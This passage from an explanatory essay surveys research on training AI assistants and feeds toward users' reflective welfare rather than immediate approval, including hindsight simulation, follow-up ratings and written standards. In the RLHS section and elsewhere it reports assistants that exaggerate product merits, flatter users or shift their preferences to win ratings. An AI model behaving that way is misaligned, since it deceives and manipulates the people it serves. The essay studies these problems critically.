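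Christian Schubert objected that people sometimes want to limit their own future options in order to develop themselves. Sugden's *Opportunity and Preference Learning* answers that such wishes are less common than Schubert suggests. The evidence is mixed. Few smokers agreed to a penalty for failing to quit, but over a third of the South African households put their discount at risk. Sugden's approach is also less useful for deciding what to show first. It supports selling both cake and fruit, but the seller still has to choose which to put at the front.

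### Regret about too much restraint

Reflection may not always favour work over leisure and fruit over cake, though people who appeal to it often assume that it does. Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed* (2009) describes a study by Keinan and Kivetz in which college students said they had spent too much time relaxing during a recent winter break, but too much time studying and working during the previous year's break.

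Keinan and Kivetz explain the reversal by arguing that guilt about indulgence fades, while the sense of having missed out lasts or grows. Skipping one party to work seems harmless, because there will be others. A person may notice only later that they skipped nearly all of them.

Some people even guard against their own tendency to put necessities before enjoyment. In earlier research by Kivetz and Simonson, participants chose luxury rewards over cash of equal or greater value, and explained that they would otherwise have spent the money on necessities.

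In *Exerting self-control ≠ sacrificing pleasure*, Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Eun Huh (2020) argue that a choice is a failure of self-control when it violates a person's own long-term goals and the person expects to regret it, so choosing pleasure is not in itself a failure. On this view, a student who wants to see more of her friends can fail at self-control by staying in the library. The regrets that Keinan and Kivetz found are therefore evidence against a designer's assumption that everyone would, on reflection, choose the healthy or productive option, not against reflective judgement itself.

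A harder problem is that the same student may decide in January that she relaxed too much and a year later that she worked too hard. By then she can see how one choice fitted into a pattern, but she may also have forgotten how close she came to failing an exam. A designer who asks for her judgement has to choose when to ask, and the timing can determine her answer.

### Remembered and lived experience

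Judgements about the past also depend on memory, which can be wrong in predictable ways. In a study titled *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues had people hold one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the same people held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C. Most people found the extra half minute less painful, but it still hurt. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, a significant majority chose the longer one.

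People's memories of pain seem to depend mainly on its worst moment and its end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pain is 8 out of 10 for the first 60 seconds and 6 for the extra 30.

| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Pain added up over every second | 480 | 660 |
| Average of the worst and last moments | 8 | 7 |

The long trial contains all the pain of the short one and more, but it leaves a better memory.

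In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested the effect on 682 patients. For half of them, doctors left the tip of the instrument resting in place for up to three minutes at the end of the procedure, which made the final moments less painful. These patients later rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the others. The length of the procedure barely correlated with how unpleasant patients remembered it to be (0.10, compared with 0.44 for the worst moment).

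These results are evidence against taking hindsight ratings at face value, but weaker evidence against trusting informed reflection. People in the cold-water experiment chose from memory. If someone had told them that the long trial was the short one plus 30 more seconds of pain, many would probably have chosen differently.

Preferring the better memory can also be reasonable. Of the patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences, 45% returned for another within about five years, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. A less painful memory might therefore encourage people to have a test that could save their lives. In the trial, 53% of the patients with the gentler ending returned, compared with 48% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, though it became statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for medical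 history.

Memory could also make people too critical of small pleasures. A person may remember almost nothing of two hours spent watching mildly amusing videos, and so later call the time wasted despite having enjoyed most of it.

### Can anyone know enough to advise themselves?

Philosophers have attacked the idea of an ideally informed judge. In Richard Brandt's version, as Adler describes it, a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly imagines the relevant facts. David Velleman objected in 1988 that the same facts can be imagined in more than one way. A smoker can learn about lung cancer from a percentage, a photograph or a story, and each may affect the desire to smoke differently. If no presentation is neutral, there may be no single answer to what a fully informed smoker would want.

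David Sobel objected in 1994 that an adviser may be unable to compare whole lives fairly, because that requires knowing how each one feels from the inside. Part of what it is like to live in a closed religious community, for example, may be never having known anything else, and an adviser who remembers other lives cannot have that experience. If the adviser tries the lives one after another, memories of the earlier ones will affect how the later ones feel. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, it is unclear how to compare them all fairly once the memories return.

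These objections are serious for anyone who defines welfare as whatever an ideal adviser would recommend, but they matter less for everyday decisions. Railton's traveller doesn't need to know what every possible life is like, only that he is dehydrated. A designer can try to correct particular errors without claiming to know what a perfectly informed user would want. But correcting one error does not guarantee a better decision, as with the shopper who keeps buying cotton bags to help the climate.

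### Judgements that change when researchers ask again

Training an AI system on considered judgements is hard if those judgements are unstable. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs. Six appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the layout so that people would not recognise the repeats.

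Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, answers to the same pair differed from the person's most common answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone choosing at random would score about 34% to 38% on this measure, so people were more than halfway to random on the least stable pair. Answers were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

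Some people took fewer features into account in their decisions as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been bored. Other people's decisions varied without a clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that a developer should follow real changes of mind and ignore those caused by tiredness or inattention, but a developer cannot tell which is which from people's choices alone.

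These were answers to a long survey, so they may be less stable than judgements people reach after discussion or a night's sleep. Given these results, a developer could ask important questions more than once and treat an answer that keeps changing as a sign that the person has no settled view.

### Systems that change their users' judgement

A system can also change how a person judges it. In this example with invented numbers, someone rates three possible feeds before using any of them. The last column shows the ratings they would give after a month with each.

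| Feed | Rating in advance | Rating after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Careful news reports | 6 | 6 |
| Conspiracy videos | 3 | 9 |
| An introduction to opera | 3 | 9 |

The ratings are the same whether the feed has taught the user something or misled them, so a designer who goes by the later ratings has as much reason to choose the conspiracy videos as the opera. Going by the earlier ratings would mean rejecting both, and the user would never discover opera.

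*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows that training methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for changing its users' preferences in ways the users may not truly want. The paper also compares eight possible definitions of a well-behaved system and finds that each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system could do little.

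Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that developers try to govern how people's preferences change instead of just satisfying them. They want such changes to be reflectively endorsed, grounded in evidence and protected against manipulation. Endorsement alone would not be enough, because the person who now believes the conspiracy videos also endorses the change. Some Claude users likewise kept their false beliefs and went on giving high ratings. It would help to ask whether people still approve once they know how the system influenced them. An opera lover would probably not mind learning that the service had recommended opera to broaden their taste, but someone who learned that it had picked conspiracy videos to keep them watching might feel differently.

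### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, as people expect doctors and teachers to do, rather than aim at anyone's preferences, whether momentary or reflective. For a general-purpose chatbot, the standard would be that of a good assistant.

A good assistant, as they describe it, does not assume that it knows what a person wants, or that a preference from one setting applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It gives a person's underlying values more weight than a passing request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade someone who wants to hurt somebody out of anger, and might refuse to help.

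They argue that RLHF already works partly in this way. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether it would improve their own lives, just as someone can recognise a good bread knife without wanting one. The ratings are therefore evidence about a standard, and developers can correct ratings that fall short of it. If raters prefer flattery, for instance, a developer can say they have misjudged what a good adviser does.

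This approach avoids some of the problems with idealised preferences. An assistant can tell Joe about the cake and the fruit without deciding which he really prefers. A norm against manipulation applies even if users would later be grateful for being manipulated.

People disagree about what a good assistant does. Some would want it to warn a user about gambling, and others would call that nagging. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the people affected should negotiate and agree on the standards. This again relies on reflective judgement, but people apply it to general rules rather than to their own latest conversation, so they can discuss a rule against flattery when nobody is flattering them.

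In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) points out that standards vary even within one workplace. Nurses may emphasise care for the whole patient, while doctors emphasise accurate diagnosis. Li also warns that asking communities to set the norms puts the work on them, and some have fewer resources for it than others.

### When overriding a choice is easiest to defend

A reflective judgement has a stronger claim to outweigh a person's choice when it is her own judgement rather than someone else's theory about her. If she sets a usage limit for an app on Sunday, that is a good reason for the app to interrupt her on Monday. The reason is stronger if she repeats the judgement in different moods and at different times, because it is then less likely to come from passing guilt or a distorted memory.

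A person's reflective judgement should also count for more when someone can identify a mistake in the choice. A household that overpays for identical electricity has plainly made one, but a person who prefers cake to a slightly longer life may not have. The judgement should count for more when the possible harm is serious, too. A company has less reason to interfere with how someone spends an evening than with a dose of medicine, because a wrong dose can do permanent harm and a wasted evening usually can't.

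A weak case for overriding a person's choice may justify a reminder or a default they can change, but not a ban. A designer's claim about what people would prefer on reflection also deserves more suspicion when the designer benefits from it. For example, a streaming service has more to gain from deciding that its customers would prefer its own productions than from suggesting that they go to bed.

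### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a person's own good never justifies forcing them, partly because people know far more about their own lives than officials do. His argument is persuasive for matters of taste, but less so when the choice depends on facts the person lacks, as with the traveller who craves milk.

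Thaler and Sunstein answer that some influence is unavoidable. They are right, since a cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter and a feed has to put something at the top. But this does not show that the cafeteria manager should decide by guessing what is good for people. She could instead ask the customers how they want the counter arranged.

Another objection, from Hausman and Welch, is that a nudge that exploits a psychological weakness reduces people's control over their own evaluations, even if it benefits them, whereas rational persuasion respects that control. A designer can partly meet this objection by telling people about the nudge and making it easy to reverse. Some nudges, such as a reminder to take a break, still work when people know what they are for.

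Infante and colleagues warn against disguising paternalism as the correction of mistakes. When a parent limits a two-year-old's chocolate, the child is not making a mistake, because the chocolate is pleasurable and the child cannot yet understand the reasons against it. The parent openly takes responsibility for the decision. An official who thinks adults should eat less chocolate could do the same, but would then have to explain why adults should not decide for themselves.

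Making a chatbot franker needs much less justification than imposing a ban, because it takes no option away and influences people by giving them reasons, which they can reject.

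## What could products and AI systems be optimised for instead?

A developer who stops training on momentary approval needs another score to train on. The main candidates are whether users return, patterns in when they return, surveys, hindsight ratings, written standards, and rules that users work out together. None of these measures reflective welfare directly, so each can fail differently.

Suppose a student, Maya, asks an assistant for help with a history essay due the next morning. The assistant can write the essay for her, or it can ask what she wants to argue and comment on her own draft. That evening, she would probably rate the finished essay higher. The kind of help she would endorse later depends on what she wants. She may never miss the writing practice if she is a chemistry student taking one compulsory history course, but she probably will if she hopes to become a historian.

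### Return visits

Retention is the extent to which people keep choosing to use a product. Companies usually measure it by counting sessions or daily or monthly active users. It looks like a better target than time spent, because people usually decide to open an app but may watch the next video without deciding to.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that return visits are hard to train on directly because they are rare, arrive late and are only partly due to any one recommendation. The researchers therefore looked for behaviour within a visit that could stand in for return visits. They identified people who had used a service on at most one day a week for two weeks, then on at least three days a week for the next two. They checked what these people had done more than usual around the time their use increased, and listed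 behaviours to test on live users. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a system for Pinterest, an image-sharing service, that ranks items higher if the user seems likely to save and revisit them.

Measuring engagement over a longer period seems to favour better content. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) combines public evidence with the experience of 18 workshop participants, most of them from large platforms. When YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

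But people also return to a product out of habit, or because their friends are there. Students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok still used it. Cunningham and colleagues also report that when platforms moved people to a roughly newest-first feed, those people came back less, and the effect lasted for months or years. A company that maximised return visits would therefore keep ranking by engagement, even though Twitter's users disliked the political posts they were shown under that kind of ranking.

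OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company cares more about whether people do what they came to do. But it also tracks how many return each day, week or month, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That is reasonable for someone who translates letters every week, but less so when a good service would leave people needing it less.

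Suppose Maya has eight essays a year for three years. If the assistant writes them all, she comes back 24 times. If it coaches her to manage alone, and she needs help with eight essays in the first year, five in the second and two in the third, she comes back 15 times. A developer who judged the assistant by counting visits would conclude that coaching worked less well.

### Surveys about time well spent

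A platform can instead ask people about what they have just seen, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" It surveys a small random sample, which keeps the heaviest users from dominating the answers. Because few people answer, it trains a model to predict what everyone else would have said, and adds the prediction to the ranking formula alongside likes and replies. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys.

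Predictions of people's survey answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. At that level, posts with predictions one standard deviation above average get real answers only about 0.2 standard deviations above average. Small improvements can still add up over many posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to help rank political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms also found that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

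Users' answers to surveys depend on the wording. People often answer differently when a platform asks whether a post angers them than when it asks whether the post would anger others. On five-point scales they rarely choose anything below a four, so YouTube once offered "not good" followed by four levels of praise, ending in "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose its question to suit its purposes. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That may have been a good policy, but if they are right, the company used the survey partly to justify a decision rather than to find out what users thought.

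Most of these questions also come straight after the post, so the answers are still in-the-moment ratings. Platforms can instead ask about the whole last session when somebody next opens the app, or about life in general, but any one change has little effect on those answers. Changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A company would need about 6,300 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations.

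What the assistant asks Maya matters as much as when it asks. If it asks whether her time was well spent, she may give it full marks for saving her five hours. Coaching would score higher if it asked how much she learned, but that measure is only fair if she wanted to learn. A fairer survey would ask her before the session what she wanted, and afterwards whether she got it.

### Hindsight ratings from simulated consequences

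When people rate advice just after reading it, they are partly predicting how things will turn out. The assistant can influence that prediction, so it can earn a better rating by raising false hopes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose a way to remove this incentive. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and in their main example it works like this:

1. A language model plays a customer who asks the assistant about three products. The assistant can see all their features, but the customer cannot. The customer then buys one or none.
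2. Another model simulates what happens next. For instance, the customer finds that their new television lacks the 8K resolution they wanted.
3. An evaluator, also a language model, compares two such episodes, knowing how each turned out, and picks the better service.
4. The assistant trains on these picks, as it would in ordinary RLHF.

The simulator's assessment of the products does not depend on what the assistant told the customer. The assessment may be wrong, but exaggerating a television's merits cannot make it more favourable, so the assistant has no incentive to exaggerate. The assistant can still change the outcome by influencing what the customer buys, as a good adviser should.

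Liang and colleagues scored each decision to measure how well customers did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $800 when $600 would have been enough scored 0.75. As the assistant trained on immediate ratings, the simulated customers became more satisfied, but their average score fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing.

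The researchers then tested two trained assistants on 200 people, half of whom used each one.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the decision, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

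The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the more honest assistant. The training also carried over somewhat to other tasks. The model trained on hindsight did better than the original on tests for made-up facts, but only slightly better on a sycophancy test (0.667 against 0.685, where lower is better).

This is strong evidence that hindsight can stop an assistant from lying about products, but shopping is an easy case. The researchers gave people a requirement such as 8K resolution, and a hidden table recorded whether each product met it. For advice about leaving a job, a simulator would have to guess what would happen over several years, and the evaluator would have to decide which life was better. Liang and colleagues accept that longer and more complicated chains of events will need other kinds of simulation. The test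 also could not measure regret over a missed opportunity, because people who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating.

A simulator might predict that Maya will get a good mark for the ghostwritten essay and then struggle in a handwritten exam in June. Her hindsight rating would then favour coaching. But the simulator would need data showing that she has an exam and cares more about it than about a free evening.

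### Asking people again after they act

Asking people to rate an answer after they have experienced its consequences avoids the need to guess what those consequences will be. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer twice. It first asks after a conversation on one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework. It then checks the emails the person opens in Gmail. If an email is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, the extension shows the old answer and asks whether the person would now rate it differently. For example, someone who had asked about cheap destinations might be asked again on opening a booking confirmation.

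Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

Most changes were for the worse, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). With five independent tests, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will pass the 0.05 threshold by luck. The study is too small to show how often people change their minds, but it gives examples of why they do. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, before learning that the policy no longer existed. A simulator with the same outdated information would have missed the mistake. Another participant raised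 their rating after reading several papers.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues have not yet used these ratings to train a model. Their method misses anything that isn't recorded in Gmail, and the repeated questions may make people more critical. One participant said the surveys had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with her.

About 69% of the conversations were about homework, which is Maya's situation. But two days after handing in an essay, she may not have her mark. If the goal is for her to be able to write the next one alone, the follow-up has to come at the end of term.

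### Inferring considered preferences from behaviour

Asking people what they value takes effort, so some researchers hope to infer this from when they visit. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from Kleinberg's model, in which a person has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. They assume that a gripping session brings someone back soon and then loses its effect, while a valuable one keeps bringing them back over a longer period.

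They express this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another, as an earthquake does with aftershocks:

visit rate = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

The sum runs over all past visits, and s is the time since each one. μ is the rate at which the person would visit regardless of past visits. Each past visit leads directly to an average of α₁ extra visits through impulse and α₂ through value. The impulse effect fades at rate β₁ and the value effect at a slower rate, β₂. The researchers' simulations use β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. If time is in days, 98% of the extra visits due to impulse come within a day, compared with 63% of those due to value.

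Both α₁ and α₂ depend on what the person saw during the visit. With enough visits, a company could estimate which content produces the short-lived effect and which produces the lasting one, then rank content by its lasting effect. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the two effects can be separated under certain conditions. One condition is that the choice of content does not depend on when the person visited before, and personalised feeds seldom meet it.

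Their experiments used visits simulated with the same model, so they show that the method works if the model is right. The mathematics separates a fast effect from a slow one, but the researchers only assume that the slow one reflects value. They say they do not model long-term addiction. Habits can also last, and a lasting habit would look like value in this model. For example, economists paid people to use their phones less, and those people were still using them less weeks after the payments ended.

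The same thing would happen with Maya. If the assistant wrote her essays, she would return every few weeks for as long as she had essays to hand in. Her visits would look calm and deliberate whether she was glad to be rid of the work or could no longer do it herself.

### Written standards

A developer can also write down how an assistant should behave and use the text in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets out Anthropic's standards for its model Claude. Under these standards, reliance on Claude is acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. Claude is also meant to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives.

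This standard handles Maya's case better than any count of visits. If she has said she wants to become a historian, the assistant should offer to coach her, and if she has not mentioned a goal, it can ask. It does not have to wait until June to see what happened. But a model can misapply the standard in either direction. The constitution tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage excessive reliance, and also not to lecture them or assume too much about what they "really" want.

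Anthropic says its constitution plays a crucial role in training, but that Claude's behaviour may not always match the standards it sets. The company's study of personal guidance found some sycophancy, but less in a later model trained on practice conversations aimed at the problem. This is some evidence that developers can move a model towards a standard once they measure how far it falls short. The study did not test the rule about reliance, because nobody asked users months later whether they endorsed how much they had come to depend on Claude.

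OpenAI similarly says it wants ChatGPT to help people think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, instead of answering for them. It has added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It has also worked with more than 90 doctors to write marking schemes for long conversations, which turn a general aim into criteria testers can score. Its statement includes no results from the reminders or the marking schemes.

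### Deliberation among users

Every objective so far concerns the person using the product. Suppose Maya's university gives top marks to the best ten essays in a class of 30. Each student does better by submitting a polished essay written by the assistant, whatever the others do. If all 30 do this, ten still get top marks, but everyone misses the practice of writing. Maya might endorse her choice even on reflection, since writing her own essay would only have lowered her rank.

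The students and their teacher could instead discuss what help they want the assistant to give the whole class. They might decide that it should comment on essays that count towards a mark but not write them. The university could then ask the developer for a version that follows this rule. Discussion has an advantage over a vote because people have to give their reasons. In Mongin's example of the bridge, both groups would have discovered that they were voting for it because they hoped for opposite results.

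Platforms use a simpler substitute, sometimes called bridging, which gives more weight to content that people with different views respond to. In an internal Facebook study from 2020, comments that attracted a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that attracted one side. Twitter used a similar idea to choose which users' notes to display on misleading tweets, and its researchers found that people rated the chosen notes as more helpful. These results are encouraging for ranking, but bridging doesn't include a step where people hear arguments and reconsider their views. It also counts only a platform's users, so it would leave out the students who did not use TikTok, who were willing to pay the most to make others quit.

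Deliberation is slow, and people with the most free time or confidence can dominate it. A rule that suits 28 students may also harm the other two. If one of them is dyslexic and needs help with drafting, the class has to allow an exception, and averaging everyone's views would not reveal that need.

### The case against "alignment myopia"

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that the whole field relies too heavily on short-term signals. They use "alignment myopia" to mean training that concentrates on immediate preferences and neglects later consequences. People report relief, confidence and saved time straight away, so these benefits show up in ratings. Any costs build up over many conversations, and no single rating records them.

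They apply this argument to thinking, relationships, emotions, and people's sense of identity and control over their lives. In one study they cite, cancer specialists who used AI for a year became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. Relying on AI can defeat its own purpose, because specialists need that expertise to check the AI's work. It can also affect people other than the user. If many students take their ideas from the same assistant, their essays may become more alike, and people who look everything up may contribute less for others to learn from.

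The paper reviews other people's research and does not claim that training on approval is the only cause of these problems. Some of the evidence it cites is modest. For example, Ibrahim's three-week trial of an affirming chatbot found only a small fall in satisfaction with social life. The same assistant can help or harm depending on how people use it, and Denton and colleagues report that AI can support learning if teachers or designers structure its use carefully. The evidence therefore supports measuring long-term effects more strongly than it supports the claim that those effects are usually bad.

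The researchers do not think retention solves the problem, because addiction can also raise retention. They also warn against replacing immediate preferences with "a single fixed conception of long-term welfare". People and cultures disagree about what makes a life go well, and what benefits one person may harm others. The researchers want developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period, by which values, and who gains and who loses. An assistant that always refused to write essays would not meet this standard, because it would impose the historian's goal on the chemist.

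### Training for longer horizons

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. Users would pick a role for the assistant: a concierge who does the task, a collaborator who thinks it through with them, or a coach who challenges them. The assistant would explain any disagreement by referring to the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it.

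The paper describes three possible training signals for such a mode, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Signal | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Features of a single reply | Graders check, for example, whether the reply comforts the user without endorsing their version of events | Evidence that these features lead to better outcomes |
| Predicted outcome | A model reads part of a conversation and predicts how things will turn out | A definition of a good outcome, and past examples to learn from |
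| Comparison of whole conversations | Training favours conversations that people regret less later | Weeks or months of follow-up |

The third signal comes closest to reflective judgement. The first is the most practical, but it could become another misleading proxy if nobody checks it against later outcomes. For example, an assistant might learn to add "have you considered her point of view?" to every reply without helping anyone.

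In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) recommend following people up with questionnaires that psychologists have already tested, given at intervals during randomised trials. They say this is hard because participants drop out, and those who stay may behave differently because they know that researchers are reading their conversations. Having a model estimate people's well-being from what they type would be easier, but they regard such estimates as weak approximations.

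Making the mode optional addresses much of the worry about paternalism, but few people may use it. At most platforms in the workshop, only a few per cent of users used the ranking controls. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Anderson and colleagues accept that defaults and labels steer people even when they are free to choose. A company could reduce the problem by asking new users which role they want, without preselecting one.

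### Combining a fast signal with slow checks

No developer can wait six months to evaluate every decision. Fast signals are good enough for small choices that are easy to reverse, such as a menu's layout. Slow checks are worth the delay where mistakes are serious and people discover them late, as with health, money, relationships and learning.

A developer should first test whether immediate ratings, such as thumbs-up, predict users' later judgements. For an essay assistant, the developer could randomly assign students to a version that drafts or one that coaches, then ask both groups at the end of term whether they would want the same help again. If drafting gets more thumbs-up but coached students are more likely to want the same help again, thumbs-up should count for less in conversations about essays, though it may still work well for recipes. Letting students choose their version would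 make the comparison less reliable, because the two groups would probably differ from the start.

The required sample size is manageable. Suppose 70% of students endorse the current version at the end of term, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 65% under a new one. That takes about 1,400 answers per version. If one student in ten replies, the developer has to ask about 14,000 students per version. The sample should include people who have stopped using the assistant, since they may have left because it didn't help them. If the developer knows that some of the advice was wrong, it should tell people before asking whether they endorse the assistant.

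The slow measure, later endorsement, works better as a limit than as one more term in a weighted sum. In a sum, a large enough gain in ratings can make up for any loss in endorsement, as OpenAI may have found when it gave users' approval more weight in GPT-4o. With a limit, the developer can still improve ratings, but it does not release a version that lowers endorsement by more than a set amount. It should apply the limit to different groups of users as well as to the average, because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users.

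Developers should keep some of the slow answers out of training. A model trained on a measure may learn to raise the score without improving what the score is meant to measure, and the developer then needs other data to notice. Keeping a random group of users on an older version for a year or more also provides such data, and is how Facebook learned that clickbait eventually drove people away. Developers should also repeat these checks after major updates, since a new model may behave differently with the same users.

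Averages of individual ratings cannot deal with harm to other people, however long the developer waits to collect the ratings. Those cases need a rule that the affected people have had a chance to discuss, such as the one Maya's class might adopt.

When only the user's interests are at stake, the best guide is often a plan she made herself. Maya could choose the coach in September, when no essay is due. She could still switch to the concierge the night before a deadline, but the assistant could first remind her why she chose the coach.
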